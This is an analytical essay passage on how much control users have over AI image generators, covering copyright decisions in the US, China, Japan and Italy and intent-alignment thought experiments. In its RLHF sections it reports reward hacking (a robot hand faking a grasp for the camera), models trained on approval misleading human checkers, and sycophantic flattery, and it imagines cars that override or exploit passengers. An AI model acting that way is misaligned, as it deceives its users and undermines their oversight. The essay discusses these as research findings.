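One simple method is best-of-n selection. The system generates n outputs, a scoring model rates them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is re-rolling with an automatic judge. Researchers measure how far it moves the system away from its usual behaviour. If u is an output's percentile in the ranking, the best of n outputs has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and comparing that with the original, even distribution gives

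KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, here in nats (about 1.44 bits each). For n = 2,496 outputs, it comes to about 6.8 nats, or 9.8 bits. The same limit would apply whether Allen or an automatic judge did the choosing, and ten times as many outputs would raise it by only about 3.3 bits.

Preference training carries choices forward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model, which gives each clip a score r, so that

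P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

The researchers then trained the robot to earn high scores, showed people clips of its new behaviour and repeated the process. After about 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot could do backflips. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, so people taught the robot with at most about 900 bits of feedback, which took them less than an hour. Picking the best of even a billion clips of an untrained robot flailing could not have produced a backflip.

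The method also produced a well-known failure, in which people were trying to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera instead, and the people watching approved because it looked like the grasp they wanted.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for what people really want, trained smaller models to imitate it, and then selected outputs that the smaller models rated highly. The smaller models' scores kept rising as selection became more intense. The true score rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

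true score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL,

and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, figures chosen only for illustration, the true score peaks at 1.0 with the best of about 150 outputs. The best of 2,496 scores 0.91. The extra searching has mostly found outputs that exploit the scorer's mistakes.

Human judges have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human-style approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' work. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. People accepted wrong answers more often than they did before the training, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

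More recently, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found the problem in ordinary conversation. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 participants, the flattering answers left people less willing to repair a quarrel, but people rated those answers as better and trusted them more. Training a model on those ratings would therefore make it flatter users more.

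Relying on approval is relatively safe for pictures. Allen could see his whole picture, and if he liked it after a good look, not much else could be wrong with it. A programmer who approves 500 lines of code has usually seen only that it runs, and it may still fail in a case nobody has tried.

### Approving a result and having intended it

In a footnote to *Alfred Bell*, Frank retold a story from Plutarch about a painter who could not get the foam at a horse's mouth right. He lost his temper and threw his sponge at the picture, and it left the mark he had been trying for. The painter did not control the mark the sponge made, but he had wanted foam before he threw it. If someone threw a sponge at a blank wall, noticed that the stain looked like a horse and kept it, he would have approved the result just as sincerely, but he would not have intended a horse.

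A user approves a picture after it is made, so her approval can't have guided its making. It can guide the next attempt, so it matters a lot whether her choices carry forward. In a long chain of variations, her approval of the fifth picture is one of the causes of the sixth. By then she may also have formed intentions she didn't have at the start, as painters often do when they see what is on the canvas.

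A person also approves a picture as a whole. Someone who keeps the brass cowboy because of his expression also accepts the red rocket, and may never have looked at the rivets. Her choice shows that she liked this picture better than the other three, but not that she wanted the rocket red or would have minded a green one. The same difficulty arises with reward models, which need many comparisons to identify the features people were responding to.

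Like the breed of the bespectacled cat, the rivets don't support her claim to authorship, but she may be happy with them. They are a problem if she would have objected to them had she noticed them. Training a system only to win her approval does not favor rivets she would like over rivets she will overlook.

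## Drawings, edits and arrangements that do count as control

Instead of only approving a finished picture, a user can draw part of it herself, change one corner of it, or lay several pictures out on a page. The Copyright Office accepts all three as possible authorship. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the head of the Office told senators that it had registered more than 7,000 claims for works with disclaimed AI material. In January 2025 the number was in the hundreds.

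### A drawing and a photograph

Kris Kashtanova, the author of *Zarya of the Dawn*, drew a mask-like face with roses growing out of the head. Kashtanova then submitted the drawing to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a prompt that included "photorealism" and "cinematic lighting", according to IPWatchdog's *The U.S. Copyright Office, GenAI, and the Advancement of Culture* (2025). The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, "Rose Enigma", in March 2023.

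The drawing is easy to see in the final picture. The U.S. Copyright Office listed the parts of it that were visible there, including the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds, and the shape and placement of four leaves. The system made the nose, lips and buds look solid and added light and shadow. Kashtanova disclaimed those changes, and the Office limited the registration to human work that was "clearly perceptible" in the picture and "separable" from the rest.

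Image generators can work from a drawing the same way they make variations of a picture, by adding some noise but not enough to erase the layout. A drawing of four leaves shows their shapes and where they go, while a prompt for "four leaves" gives only the number.

Ankit Sahni also started from his own work, a photograph of a sunset over a building. He put it into an AI painting app called RAGHAV, along with Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number for how strongly to apply Van Gogh's style. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the resulting picture, "SURYAST". In *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), the Office's Review Board reasoned that the app, not Sahni, had determined where the sunset, clouds and building would go and what colours they would have. The Board regarded a photograph in the style of *The Starry Night* as an idea, and a single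 number as too trivial to count.

The decision is weakest on placement. The Board accepted Sahni's description of the app as one that keeps the "content" of a photograph, and such an app will mostly leave a building where the photographer put it. Sahni also pointed out that the sky filled the upper two thirds of the picture. The Board's reasoning about the colours and brushstrokes was stronger.

The Board also considered only what was new in the restyled picture, and treated the photograph as a separate work because Sahni had taken it beforehand. But Kashtanova's drawing existed beforehand too, and the Office counted it. In the Report, the Office distinguished the two cases by saying that SURYAST did not clearly show the work Sahni had put in. That is a judgment about how a picture looks, and others could reasonably disagree.

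Sahni made his case harder by naming the app as a co-author, giving its year of birth as 2020 and calling its contribution "distinct, disparate and independent". He later argued that it was only a tool, like a camera.

The dispute went to a federal court in California in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that Sahni may have a stronger case than Jason Allen, because the photograph is his and is visible in the output. It is also unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim. But Sahni argues that the Office applied a blanket rule without considering his facts, so if he wins, the court may only tell the Office to reconsider. Either way, he keeps whatever copyright he has in the photograph.

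### Arranging pictures and changing parts of them

The Office treated Kashtanova's comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, differently from "Rose Enigma". In February 2023 it decided to replace the book's original registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection and arrangement of pictures and text on each page, but not the Midjourney pictures themselves. Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright* reports that the Office considered Kashtanova's touch-ups to Zarya's lips and mouth too minor to protect.

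Elisa Shupe received a similar registration for a novel she made with ChatGPT. The registration covers her selection and arrangement of the text but not the text itself, although her lawyer said she had adjusted "almost every line in some way". The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) notes that she can probably sue someone who copies the book unchanged, but not someone who rearranges the text first.

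The parts of a single picture can count as an arrangement too. The U.S. Copyright Office gives an example from Midjourney, where a user starts with the prompt "meadow trail lithograph" and picks a picture. She draws around one region, changes "trail" to "stream", and Midjourney regenerates that region. Many programs do this, which engineers call inpainting, by combining two pictures:

result = m × new picture + (1 − m) × old picture

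Here m is 1 inside the region the user selected and 0 outside it, so the rest of the picture stays the same. Programs often apply the formula at every denoising step, which helps the new part fit its surroundings.

The Office says such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let users control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements". Whether a user has done enough for copyright depends on the case. The Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so turning one trail into a stream probably wouldn't be enough.

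Kent Keirsey, the head of an AI image company called Invoke, set out to discover how much would be enough. Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, describes how he did it:

1. Keirsey prompted an image model for fractured glass with faces in the facets and "spaghetti noodle hair", among other things.
2. He chose one of three pictures and enlarged the canvas.
3. He used inpainting more than 35 times in ten minutes, adding a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.
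4. The software saved each accepted change as a separate layer, with a record of the settings.

The Office refused to register the picture, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", in August 2024. Invoke then sent more evidence, including a video of Keirsey at work, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, quotes the letter in which the Office found enough human authorship in the "selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material". The Office also mentioned Invoke's comparison of the picture to a collage.

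PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) described the registration as protection for an artwork "entirely generated by AI". That overstates the scope of the protection. Invoke (2025) says it claimed only the arrangement of the regenerated parts, not the parts themselves.

The finished picture is not very different from the one Keirsey started with. Winshel concluded that the threshold was low, and Patry called the changes slight and thought the records had changed the Office's mind. Allen gave the Office much less evidence than Keirsey did. Records are good evidence of who did what, but relying on them favours applicants whose software keeps them.

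Even slight changes can involve many decisions. If Keirsey chose each region from only 64 possible positions, or 6 bits per choice, he could have conveyed up to 210 bits over 35 rounds about where to make changes, not counting any words he typed. Allen's choice of one picture from 2,496 could convey at most 11.3 bits.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on "selection, coordination, and arrangement"* (2025) objects that the Office makes a false distinction, because inpainting uses prompts too. It does, but the user also marks where each prompt applies, and the rest of the picture doesn't change. The Office seems to be crediting the marking and choosing, not the words. It treats the word "cheese" much like any other prompt, which is why the slice itself has no protection.

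An artist who makes a collage from old magazine cuttings owns the arrangement but none of the cuttings. Keirsey's copyright is no stranger than that, though a reader of that blog found it absurd that he would own the slice's position on the head but not the slice.

### Dividing one picture between a person and a machine

The Office's decisions fit a common rule, though SURYAST fits it awkwardly.

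| Work | What the Office credited to the person | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| "Rose Enigma" | The drawn shapes and their layout | The realistic surfaces and the lighting |
| *Zarya of the Dawn* | The text and the arrangement of the pages | The pictures |
| Shupe's novel | The arrangement of the text | The text |
| "A Single Piece of American Cheese" | The arrangement of the parts | Each part, such as the cheese |
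| "SURYAST" | An idea and a number | The whole picture |

The Office considers who determined each element of a picture rather than who controlled the whole, so a person can be the author of part of it. It counts only the person's contributions that are visible in the result. Even a good drawing would not make the user an author of any part of the result if the system had reduced it to a vague resemblance.

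The applicant records this division in a disclaimer. The U.S. Copyright Office gives "new artwork" as an example of what an applicant might claim and "some preexisting material" as an example of what she might exclude. It does not ask her to list her tools or say what proportion of the work each one produced. It compares the disclaimer to one for a new edition of an old novel, where the publisher claims the new introduction and illustrations but not the novel.

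The comparison works well for a comic book but less well for a face. Anyone can see where an introduction ends, but in "Rose Enigma" the position of the nose, which is Kashtanova's, and its realistic modelling, which is not, are in the same pixels. If a rival copied the face, a court would have to decide how much of the similarity came from Kashtanova's drawing. If the rival copied only the lighting, Kashtanova would probably have no claim.

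Registrations based on arrangement are even narrower. In *Feist*, the Supreme Court described the copyright in a compilation of facts as thin, meaning that it protects only the original selection and arrangement. A similar limit presumably applies to the cheese picture, so someone could cut out the slice and use it on a poster.

### Pictures that users can edit by asking

In footnote 7 of its brief against Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office set aside the plain-English editing models of early 2025, citing *No Elephants* (2025), an essay by the business professor Ethan Mollick. Mollick asked an older system for a room with no elephants and got elephants. A newer model left them out. In that model, the language model produced the image itself instead of sending a prompt to a separate program.

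The footnote mainly limits the scope of Allen's case, but it also shows which of the Office's arguments depend on old technology. One is that Allen could only accept or reject entire pictures. Someone who can say "keep everything, but move the lasso to his left hand" can also change part of a picture.

*EdiVal-Agent* (2025), by Tianyu Chen and colleagues, tested image-editing models on sequences of three requests, checking whether each model made the requested changes and left the rest of the image alone. The best models carried out about three quarters of first requests but got all three right in only about 40% of sequences. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 followed instructions well but was worse than some other models at preserving what the user had not asked it to change.

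A user who can undo failures needs less reliability than those figures suggest. If three quarters of edits succeed and she retries the others, 35 edits take about 47 attempts on average. This works only if she can return to the last good version and successful edits don't change something else without her noticing. The models in that test date from 2025, and newer ones surely fail less often and make fewer unintended changes.

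The element-by-element rule is still hard to apply to these models. The Office could treat the request about the lasso like one of Keirsey's edits, since the user has chosen an element and its place. It could also treat her like CCNV, the client in the dispute over Reid's sculpture, and her request as only an idea. Keirsey marked a region on the canvas, while a user who types "left hand" leaves the model to determine which pixels to change. The better view is that this difference shouldn't matter much if the lasso reliably ends up in the left hand, though the user still would not be the author of its knots.

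The Office tied its conclusion about prompts to current technology, so the same prompt could support a copyright claim with one model and not with another. Examiners would have to know what each model could do when someone used it. The rule about elements should stay useful for longer because it depends on what the person determined in a particular picture, and a better model lets her determine more of it.

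### Showing a system what is wanted

People often know what they want but describe it badly, so alignment researchers also let them demonstrate a task, correct a draft or approve a plan.

*Show, Don't Tell* (2024), by Omar Shaikh and colleagues, compared demonstrations with plain instructions. Its method, called DITTO, needs fewer than ten samples of a person's own writing. It trains a language model on automatic comparisons that follow a simple ranking:

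the person's sample > the current model's attempt > an earlier model's attempt

In a study with 16 people, text from DITTO won 72.1% of comparisons. Text from prompts the participants wrote themselves won 44.2%, and text from a bare request won 25.0%. Text from a prompt with the samples pasted in won 48.1%, so most of DITTO's advantage came from training on the samples. The study was small and concerned writing style, which is especially hard to put into an instruction.

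A demonstration can succeed without any of it appearing in the output. If a woman supplies five of her emails and the system writes a sixth that sounds just like her, the method has worked, even if she wrote none of the new sentences. The Copyright Office would treat the sixth email much as it treated Van Gogh's style in SURYAST. She owns the five emails but can't own the style they share.

Demonstrations also leave gaps. A person who shows a robot how to carry boxes around a vase may never show it what to do after bumping into the table. One mistake can take the robot somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. If it makes a mistake in a fraction ε of familiar situations, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as εT².

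Correction reduces this problem. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011), Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell let the system act, then asked an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. With this method, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly with uεT, where u measures how much trouble one mistake causes. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 2, it falls from 10 to 0.2. In a racing game, a system that learned only from demonstrations kept driving off the track even when it was given more demonstrations, while the corrected system stopped leaving the track after 15 rounds.

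Keirsey worked in a similar way, responding to the picture in front of him instead of trying to describe everything beforehand. But a correction to a picture counts towards authorship only in that picture, whereas a correction to the robot is most valuable when it changes what the robot does next time.

Users approve a plan before the system acts, so approval is useful when nobody can undo the result. An agent might list the steps for booking a trip and wait for the user to change or accept them before it pays. For authorship, changing the plan would matter more than accepting it, because a user who redraws a proposed layout has supplied some of the layout herself.

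Approval also gives people only limited protection. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people use AI agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But people too readily trusted plans that only looked plausible. For example, a traveller going to Australia might approve the plan "Book the cheapest flight to Sydney" without noticing that the agent could book a flight to Sydney, Nova Scotia.

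## How other countries weigh a user's choices

In November 2023, two months after the U.S. Copyright Office's final refusal to register Jason Allen's picture, a Chinese court gave a user the copyright in a picture he had made by typing prompts. The Chinese user seems to have made far fewer attempts than Allen. The two authorities largely agreed about how image generators work but disagreed about what a person has to do with one to be an author.

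### A portrait at dusk

The user, Li, posted a portrait of a young woman at dusk on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Liu, a blogger, used it without Li's watermark to illustrate a poem. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled that Li was the author of the image but awarded him only 500 yuan.

Li gave the court a video in which he rebuilt the picture with Stable Diffusion:

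1. He downloaded a version of the model adapted to Asian faces, and a smaller add-on for women in traditional Chinese dress.
2. He typed a prompt of 25 terms, such as "dreamy black eyes", "film grain" and "golden hour", and a much longer "negative prompt" of things to keep out. He set the seed to 2692150200 and the guidance number, the w in the formula for combining noise estimates, to 9.
3. He set the add-on's weight to 0.75 and generated a second picture.
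4. He lowered the seed by one and generated a third.
5. He added nine terms, including "shy", "cool pose" and "masterpiece", and got the final picture.

Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* says that Li selected over 150 prompts. The figure appears to count terms separated by commas, of which the judgment lists about 160, rather than separate attempts. Li generated four pictures. He had copied about 120 of the terms from an online forum, in a block of negative terms that includes "watermark" four times. The other 40 or so were his own.

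Chinese law protects original "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science. The court conceded that the model had basically drawn the lines and colours. But Li had designed the woman's appearance with his prompts, arranged the layout with his settings and kept adjusting both until he was satisfied. The court held that this reflected his aesthetic choices and personal judgment. It added that the more specific a request is, and the more it differs from other people's, the more the picture expresses the user's personality.

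That is a sensible way to judge how much of himself a user has put into a prompt. Li would get almost no credit for the block of text copied from the forum, since anyone could paste the same one. The judges recorded the copying among the facts but did not mention it when they explained why the picture was original. Their test also applies only to the prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office would probably accept that Li's request was specific but still call "dreamy black eyes" an idea.

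At the trial, Li changed individual words and settings and got different pictures. The court took this as evidence that the result was not mechanical, since other people would have typed other things and got other pictures. In its experiment with the cat, the U.S. Copyright Office instead repeated the same prompt to show how much the prompt left open. Li's changes show only that the input has some effect. Neither experiment shows whether the user wanted that effect, and Li could not have known what would change when he lowered the seed by one.

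The court also considered the comparison with commissioning a painting, where the painter normally counts as the creator. It rejected the comparison because a painter has a will of his own and an AI model does not, so nobody else could claim to be the author instead of Li. This reasoning assumes that clients lose authorship disputes only because an artist can claim authorship, which has little support in the American opinions. The Beijing judges had a policy reason to accept it, because they wanted copyright to encourage people to create with the newest tools. But showing that the machine isn't the author doesn't show that the user is, because the picture might have no author.

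Lim and Zhao (2025) report in *China's First AI-Generated Picture Copyright Infringement Case* that the judgment has taken effect and serves as a reference for similar cases. It does not bind other Chinese courts, but the People's Court in Changshu used similar reasoning to protect another AI picture. SCL, a British society for technology law, counts the Changshu ruling as the second such decision in China.

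### When the user cannot show how the picture was made

In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, China, refused to protect AI-generated designs for "butterfly chairs". According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the court noted that AI outputs are random and that the designer could not reproduce the original images even with identical prompts. There was also little evidence that she had made creative choices. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the decision as a possible move towards American practice.

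It is strange to require an author to be able to reproduce a picture, since a painter could not do it either. Whether a user can do it also depends heavily on the software. Li's program ran on his own computer and let him set the seed, but someone using a service that hides the seed may never get the same picture twice, however carefully she worked on the first. And as with the owl pitchers, a user who can repeat a picture can't necessarily choose what is in it.

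Reproducing the picture exactly is useful evidence on the narrower question of whether the claimant generated it, because hardly anyone would guess the right ten-digit seed. But the claimant may have got the settings from somebody else, since some programs save them in the picture file.

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court accepted a reconstruction of the creative process that Li made afterwards, but it later became stricter about evidence. In September 2025 it announced a decision against Zhou, who claimed to have made a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant with AI. SLW's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* quotes the court's rule that authors must explain, with evidence, "their creative thinking, the content of their input commands" and how they selected and modified the results. Linklaters' *China documentation of creative processes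 is crucial to claim copyright* advises users to keep records from the start, because courts will probably reject later reconstructions.

The reasoning in *Li v. Liu* would seem to favour Allen, who made many more attempts than Li's reconstruction shows. But he refused to disclose his prompts, and because of this change he might well have lost in Beijing by 2025 for the same reason as Zhou.

### Japan's four factors

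Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidance on AI and copyright in March 2024. The guidance isn't legally binding, as *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) points out, but it is unusually clear about what should not count. It covers four things a user might point to.

| Factor | What can support a claim | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and content of the instructions | Details that specify creative expression | A long prompt that conveys only ideas |
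| Number of attempts | Looking at each result and revising the instructions | The number by itself |
| Selection among outputs | Selection as part of a larger creative act | Simply picking one |
| Later additions and changes by a person | Creative changes, which normally have their own protection | The parts the person left alone |

Under the first factor, Japanese courts must decide where an idea ends and expression begins, as American courts must. The second factor distinguishes re-rolling from responding to each result, much as the calculations about Allen's 624 grids do.

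In November 2025, police in Chiba Prefecture referred a man to prosecutors on suspicion that he had put someone else's AI-generated picture on a book cover. The referral is not a ruling that the picture has copyright. The picture's maker told the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese newspaper, that he had used more than 20,000 prompts. Under the guidance, that number alone does not support his claim to copyright. Choosing one picture from 20,000 conveys at most 14.3 bits, only 3 more than Allen's choice from 2,496. The prosecutors would need to know how he changed his instructions from one prompt to the next.

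### Fifteen minutes of Italian brainrot

"Italian brainrot" is a group of AI-generated characters with mock-Italian names that became popular with children in early 2025. One of the best known, Tung Tung Tung Sahur, is a *kentongan*, an Indonesian drum that people beat during Ramadan to wake others for the meal before the fast. It looks like a wooden stick with a face, human arms and feet, and a baseball bat.

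Two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil, and a French rights-management company asked the Court of Genoa for an urgent injunction against a line of brainrot cards, figures and sticker albums. In an order of 6 November 2026, the judge refused because they had not shown that they probably held a copyright. The Tokyo Ticker describes the main evidence as a reconstructed ChatGPT session with six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the user discarded. The session took about 14 minutes ("only 15 minutes" in the order). The judge thought the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence, but that it did not indicate a work of authorship. An unsigned list of characters and an unproven account of the creative process did not persuade her either.

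The order was an early test of Law 132/2025, which amended the first article of Italy's copyright law to cover works made with the help of AI, as long as they result from the author's own intellectual work. Italy's highest civil court had already called for stricter scrutiny of creativity when an artist uses software, in a 2023 order that Barone (2026) cites in *E l'asino sconfisse Van Gogh*, a lecture on AI and copyright.

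The refusal is only interim, and the claimants reserved their unfair competition claim for a full trial. News coverage emphasized the lack of proof more than the number of prompts. Dosi (2026), in *Tung Tung Tung Sahur, il tribunale di Genova respinge i creator*, reports that the judge found too little evidence of the two creators' creative contribution. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI*, concludes that creating something is not enough without proof of authorship.

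Time is a poor guide to control, so the remark about 15 minutes still deserves scrutiny. Kent Keirsey needed only ten minutes to make the edits whose arrangement the U.S. Copyright Office registered. Li's reconstruction shows four pictures, fewer than the Genoa session produced. It would be much better to judge control by what the six prompts specified and whether ChatGPT followed them than by how long they took.

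A court in California is hearing a dispute over the same character. Central Florida Public Media's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that a French company, Mementum Lab, asked Do Big Studios, which makes the game *Steal a Brainrot*, to pay for a licence. Do Big sued instead, arguing that nobody owns a character made by AI. According to court records, Fernanda Bagas Indrastata, an Indonesian who uses the name Noxa, made the character with seven prompts in 15 minutes.

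Mementum's lawyer, Steven Stein, said that a picture he drew in 30 seconds could have copyright too. He is right that speed doesn't disqualify an author, but he would decide every line of that picture himself. He also argued that the story behind the character proves that a human made it. The story shows where the idea of a walking drum came from, but it is little evidence of who decided the shape of the face.

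The case may not settle any of this. Mementum has not tried to register a copyright in the United States, and it countersued under trademark law, which protects signs that show buyers where a product comes from. A trademark claim depends on how the company has used the character in business, so Mementum could win without showing that Noxa controlled what the image generator produced.

### Prague, Seoul and London

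In October 2023, a Prague court reached a result close to the American one. The claimant had asked DALL·E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting in Prague, with only their hands showing. A law firm copied the picture from his website. The court rejected his claim because the picture was not the creation of a natural person, and it treated the prompt as at most a theme or idea. His only evidence that he had written the prompt was his own word, so the court, like the judge in Genoa, could have ruled against him on proof alone.

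In South Korea, the Korea Copyright Commission looks for a person's creative contribution to the finished product. It registered the film *AI Suro's Wife* as a compilation, much as the U.S. Copyright Office registered the selection and arrangement in *Zarya of the Dawn*. Germany's copyright statute limits protection to "personal intellectual creations", which suggests that Germany also looks for a human contribution.

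In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 does not require creative control for authorship of a computer-generated work with no human author. It treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary" for creating the work as its author. Parliament wrote this rule long before AI image generators existed, and it isn't obvious who makes the arrangements when someone uses one. The user chooses the words of the prompt and starts the process, but the AI company built the model and runs it. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the judge treated the game's designer as the author of the images on the screen, not the player whose shots had produced them.

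If the rule favours users, someone who typed "robot cowboy" and accepted the first picture could own it. Ownership would then go to the person who caused the work to exist, even if they decided nothing about how it looks. From December 2024 to February 2025, the British government consulted on abolishing the rule.

### Measures that a user could inflate

Nobody can observe creative control directly, so judges and officials rely on factors that tend to accompany it. Users can easily increase most of these factors without gaining any control.

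| Measure | Where it has mattered | How to raise it without gaining control |
|---|---|---|
| Amount typed | Japan, if the words specify expression | Paste a block of terms from a forum |
| Number of attempts | Japan, if the user revises the prompt | Re-roll, with a trivial change each time |
| Time spent | Genoa | Work slowly |
| Effect of changing the input | Beijing, 2023 | Change the seed |
| Ability to repeat the picture | Zhangjiagang | Write down the seed |
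| Records of the process | Beijing, 2025; Genoa | Keep a full log of re-rolls |
| Visible traces of the user's own material | United States | Trace an AI picture and submit the tracing as a sketch |

These measures can also miss real control. A user might paste in a prompt that specifies the colour of each of 1,024 squares, which takes a few seconds, and get the right picture the first time. She would have determined the picture completely with one attempt, no revisions and almost no recorded time.

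Time and the number of attempts are the worst measures of a user's control. Both can increase because the user lacks control, since people try again when a system doesn't follow their instructions. The U.S. Copyright Office went too far in using Allen's 624 prompts against him, but a court would make a worse mistake if it simply rewarded high numbers.

Almost any change to an image generator's input produces a different picture, so showing that a change has an effect is weak evidence of control, even if the experiment makes this test look more scientific. Li's demonstration would have been more convincing if the judge had specified the change, for example by asking him to turn the woman's head to the left and leave everything else alone.

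Records, by contrast, are evidence of what a user did, and having them doesn't mean that she did enough to count as an author. A complete and honest log could show that someone typed the same prompt 600 times and picked the prettiest result. A court that treats good records as proof of authorship would favor that person over an artist who revised every detail but saved nothing. The Tokyo Ticker already advises companies to keep dated sketches and revision notes. The advice is prudent, but it will also lead more people who controlled very little to keep good records.

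Visible traces of a user's choices are the hardest to inflate. No amount of extra prompting or waiting would have put Kashtanova's four leaves where they are in "Rose Enigma". A user could generate a face, trace it by hand and submit the tracing as her own sketch. The final picture would clearly show the outlines she traced, although an AI system chose them, but this trick works only because it hides where the outlines came from.

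A platform log that included the first picture could expose the trick. According to Linklaters, the Beijing Internet Court recommended better traceability, which would mean platforms automatically saving prompts and successive versions. These logs would be harder to invent afterwards than a user's own notes, but they would not include anything she did on another service.

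## Whether control belongs in the definition of intent alignment

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* defines intent alignment by what a system is trying to do. Copyright requires an author to have determined the result, but Christiano's definition doesn't require this of the user's instruction. Researchers could add that requirement, so that a system counts as aligned with someone only as far as her instruction controls what it does. However, a user can have either control or alignment without the other. The requirement is tempting because outsiders can observe control more easily than they can observe what a system is trying to do.

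### Four trips in a self-driving car

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, gives the example of a person telling a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the first rest stop. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes his fourth kind, delegated control, in which the system decides for itself what is best for the person in the long run.

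Yampolskiy calls all four cases "control", but the passenger's words determine less of the car's behavior in each successive case. By copyright's standard, she has the most control over the car that brakes on the highway, though she would probably prefer the one that finds a restroom.

The table separates control from alignment. In each case the passenger wants a restroom.

| | The car is trying to do what she wants | The car is not trying to do what she wants |
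|---|---|---|
| **Her words determine where it stops** | She says "stop at the next rest stop". The car takes this as her wish and stops there. | She says "stop the car". The car carries out literal commands without considering what she wants, and brakes in the middle lane. |
| **Her words do not determine where it stops** | She says nothing. The car guesses that she needs a break after three hours and pulls into a rest stop. | She asks for a rest stop. The car takes her to a restaurant that pays the manufacturer for each visitor. |

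The car that brakes in the middle lane does exactly what its passenger told it to do, just as a system engaged in specification gaming satisfies the letter of its objective. Whether the car is misaligned depends on why it brakes. If it brakes because it wrongly believes the passenger is about to be sick and wants to stop however dangerous it is, Christiano would call it aligned but incompetent.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that an intent-aligned system needs something like a hypothesis about what the person wants and has to act on it, which the literal car does not do. Happening to want the same thing as the person is not enough. A car built to seek out rest stops for their own sake would often please its passengers without trying to do what any of them wanted.

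The car that pulls in without being asked does have such a hypothesis. Its passenger may have been asleep, so she can't claim to have directed it, but she needed a good guess and the car made one.

### When a car should ignore its passenger

Suppose that after three hours on the road, 90% of passengers want a rest stop and the rest want to keep driving. A car with a timer that stops every three hours, whatever anyone says, satisfies 90% of its passengers. The uncertainty about what a given passenger wants is about 0.47 bits, and the stop doesn't reduce it, because the car would have stopped for anyone.

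A second car takes requests, but it mishears one in five as the opposite and always acts on what it heard. It satisfies only 80% of its passengers, though its behaviour carries about 0.1 bits of information about what each one wants. Its passengers have more control than the timer's passengers, but fewer of them get what they want.

The timer has no hypothesis about anyone, so it isn't aligned with the passengers it satisfies. A third car hears as badly as the second but tries to work out what each passenger wants. When it hears "keep driving", it calculates:

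P(wants to keep driving | heard "keep driving") = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A rest stop is still the better guess. When the car hears "rest stop", it is about 97% sure, by the same calculation, that the passenger wants one. It therefore stops in both cases, whatever the passenger says. The car is doing its best for each passenger, but it behaves on the road exactly as the timer does.

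This result depends on how often the car mishears requests. If it misheard fewer than one in ten, it would do better to obey. At an error rate of 1%, if the car heard "keep driving", there would be about a 92% chance that the passenger wanted to keep driving.

The car could also ask the passenger to repeat herself whenever it hears "keep driving", and go on only if it hears the same thing again. If mishearing her once makes it no more likely to mishear her again, it would satisfy 92.8% of its passengers. It would have to question 26% of them, or about nine for each additional passenger it satisfied. Christiano wrote that an aligned system would decide whether to ask by considering how important the choice was, how confident it was and how annoying the question would be. Nine questions may be too many to save one person an unwanted rest stop, but they would be worth asking if the car were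 about to spend her savings.

The averages also don't show who loses. If the same person always wants to keep driving, the third car fails her on her first trip for a good reason. By the second trip she has said "keep driving" twice, so there is a 64% chance that she means it. A car still trying to do what she wants would now keep driving. So a system can be aligned with someone who has no control over it, but if it keeps trying to do what she wants, her instructions will usually start to affect what it does once they are informative enough.

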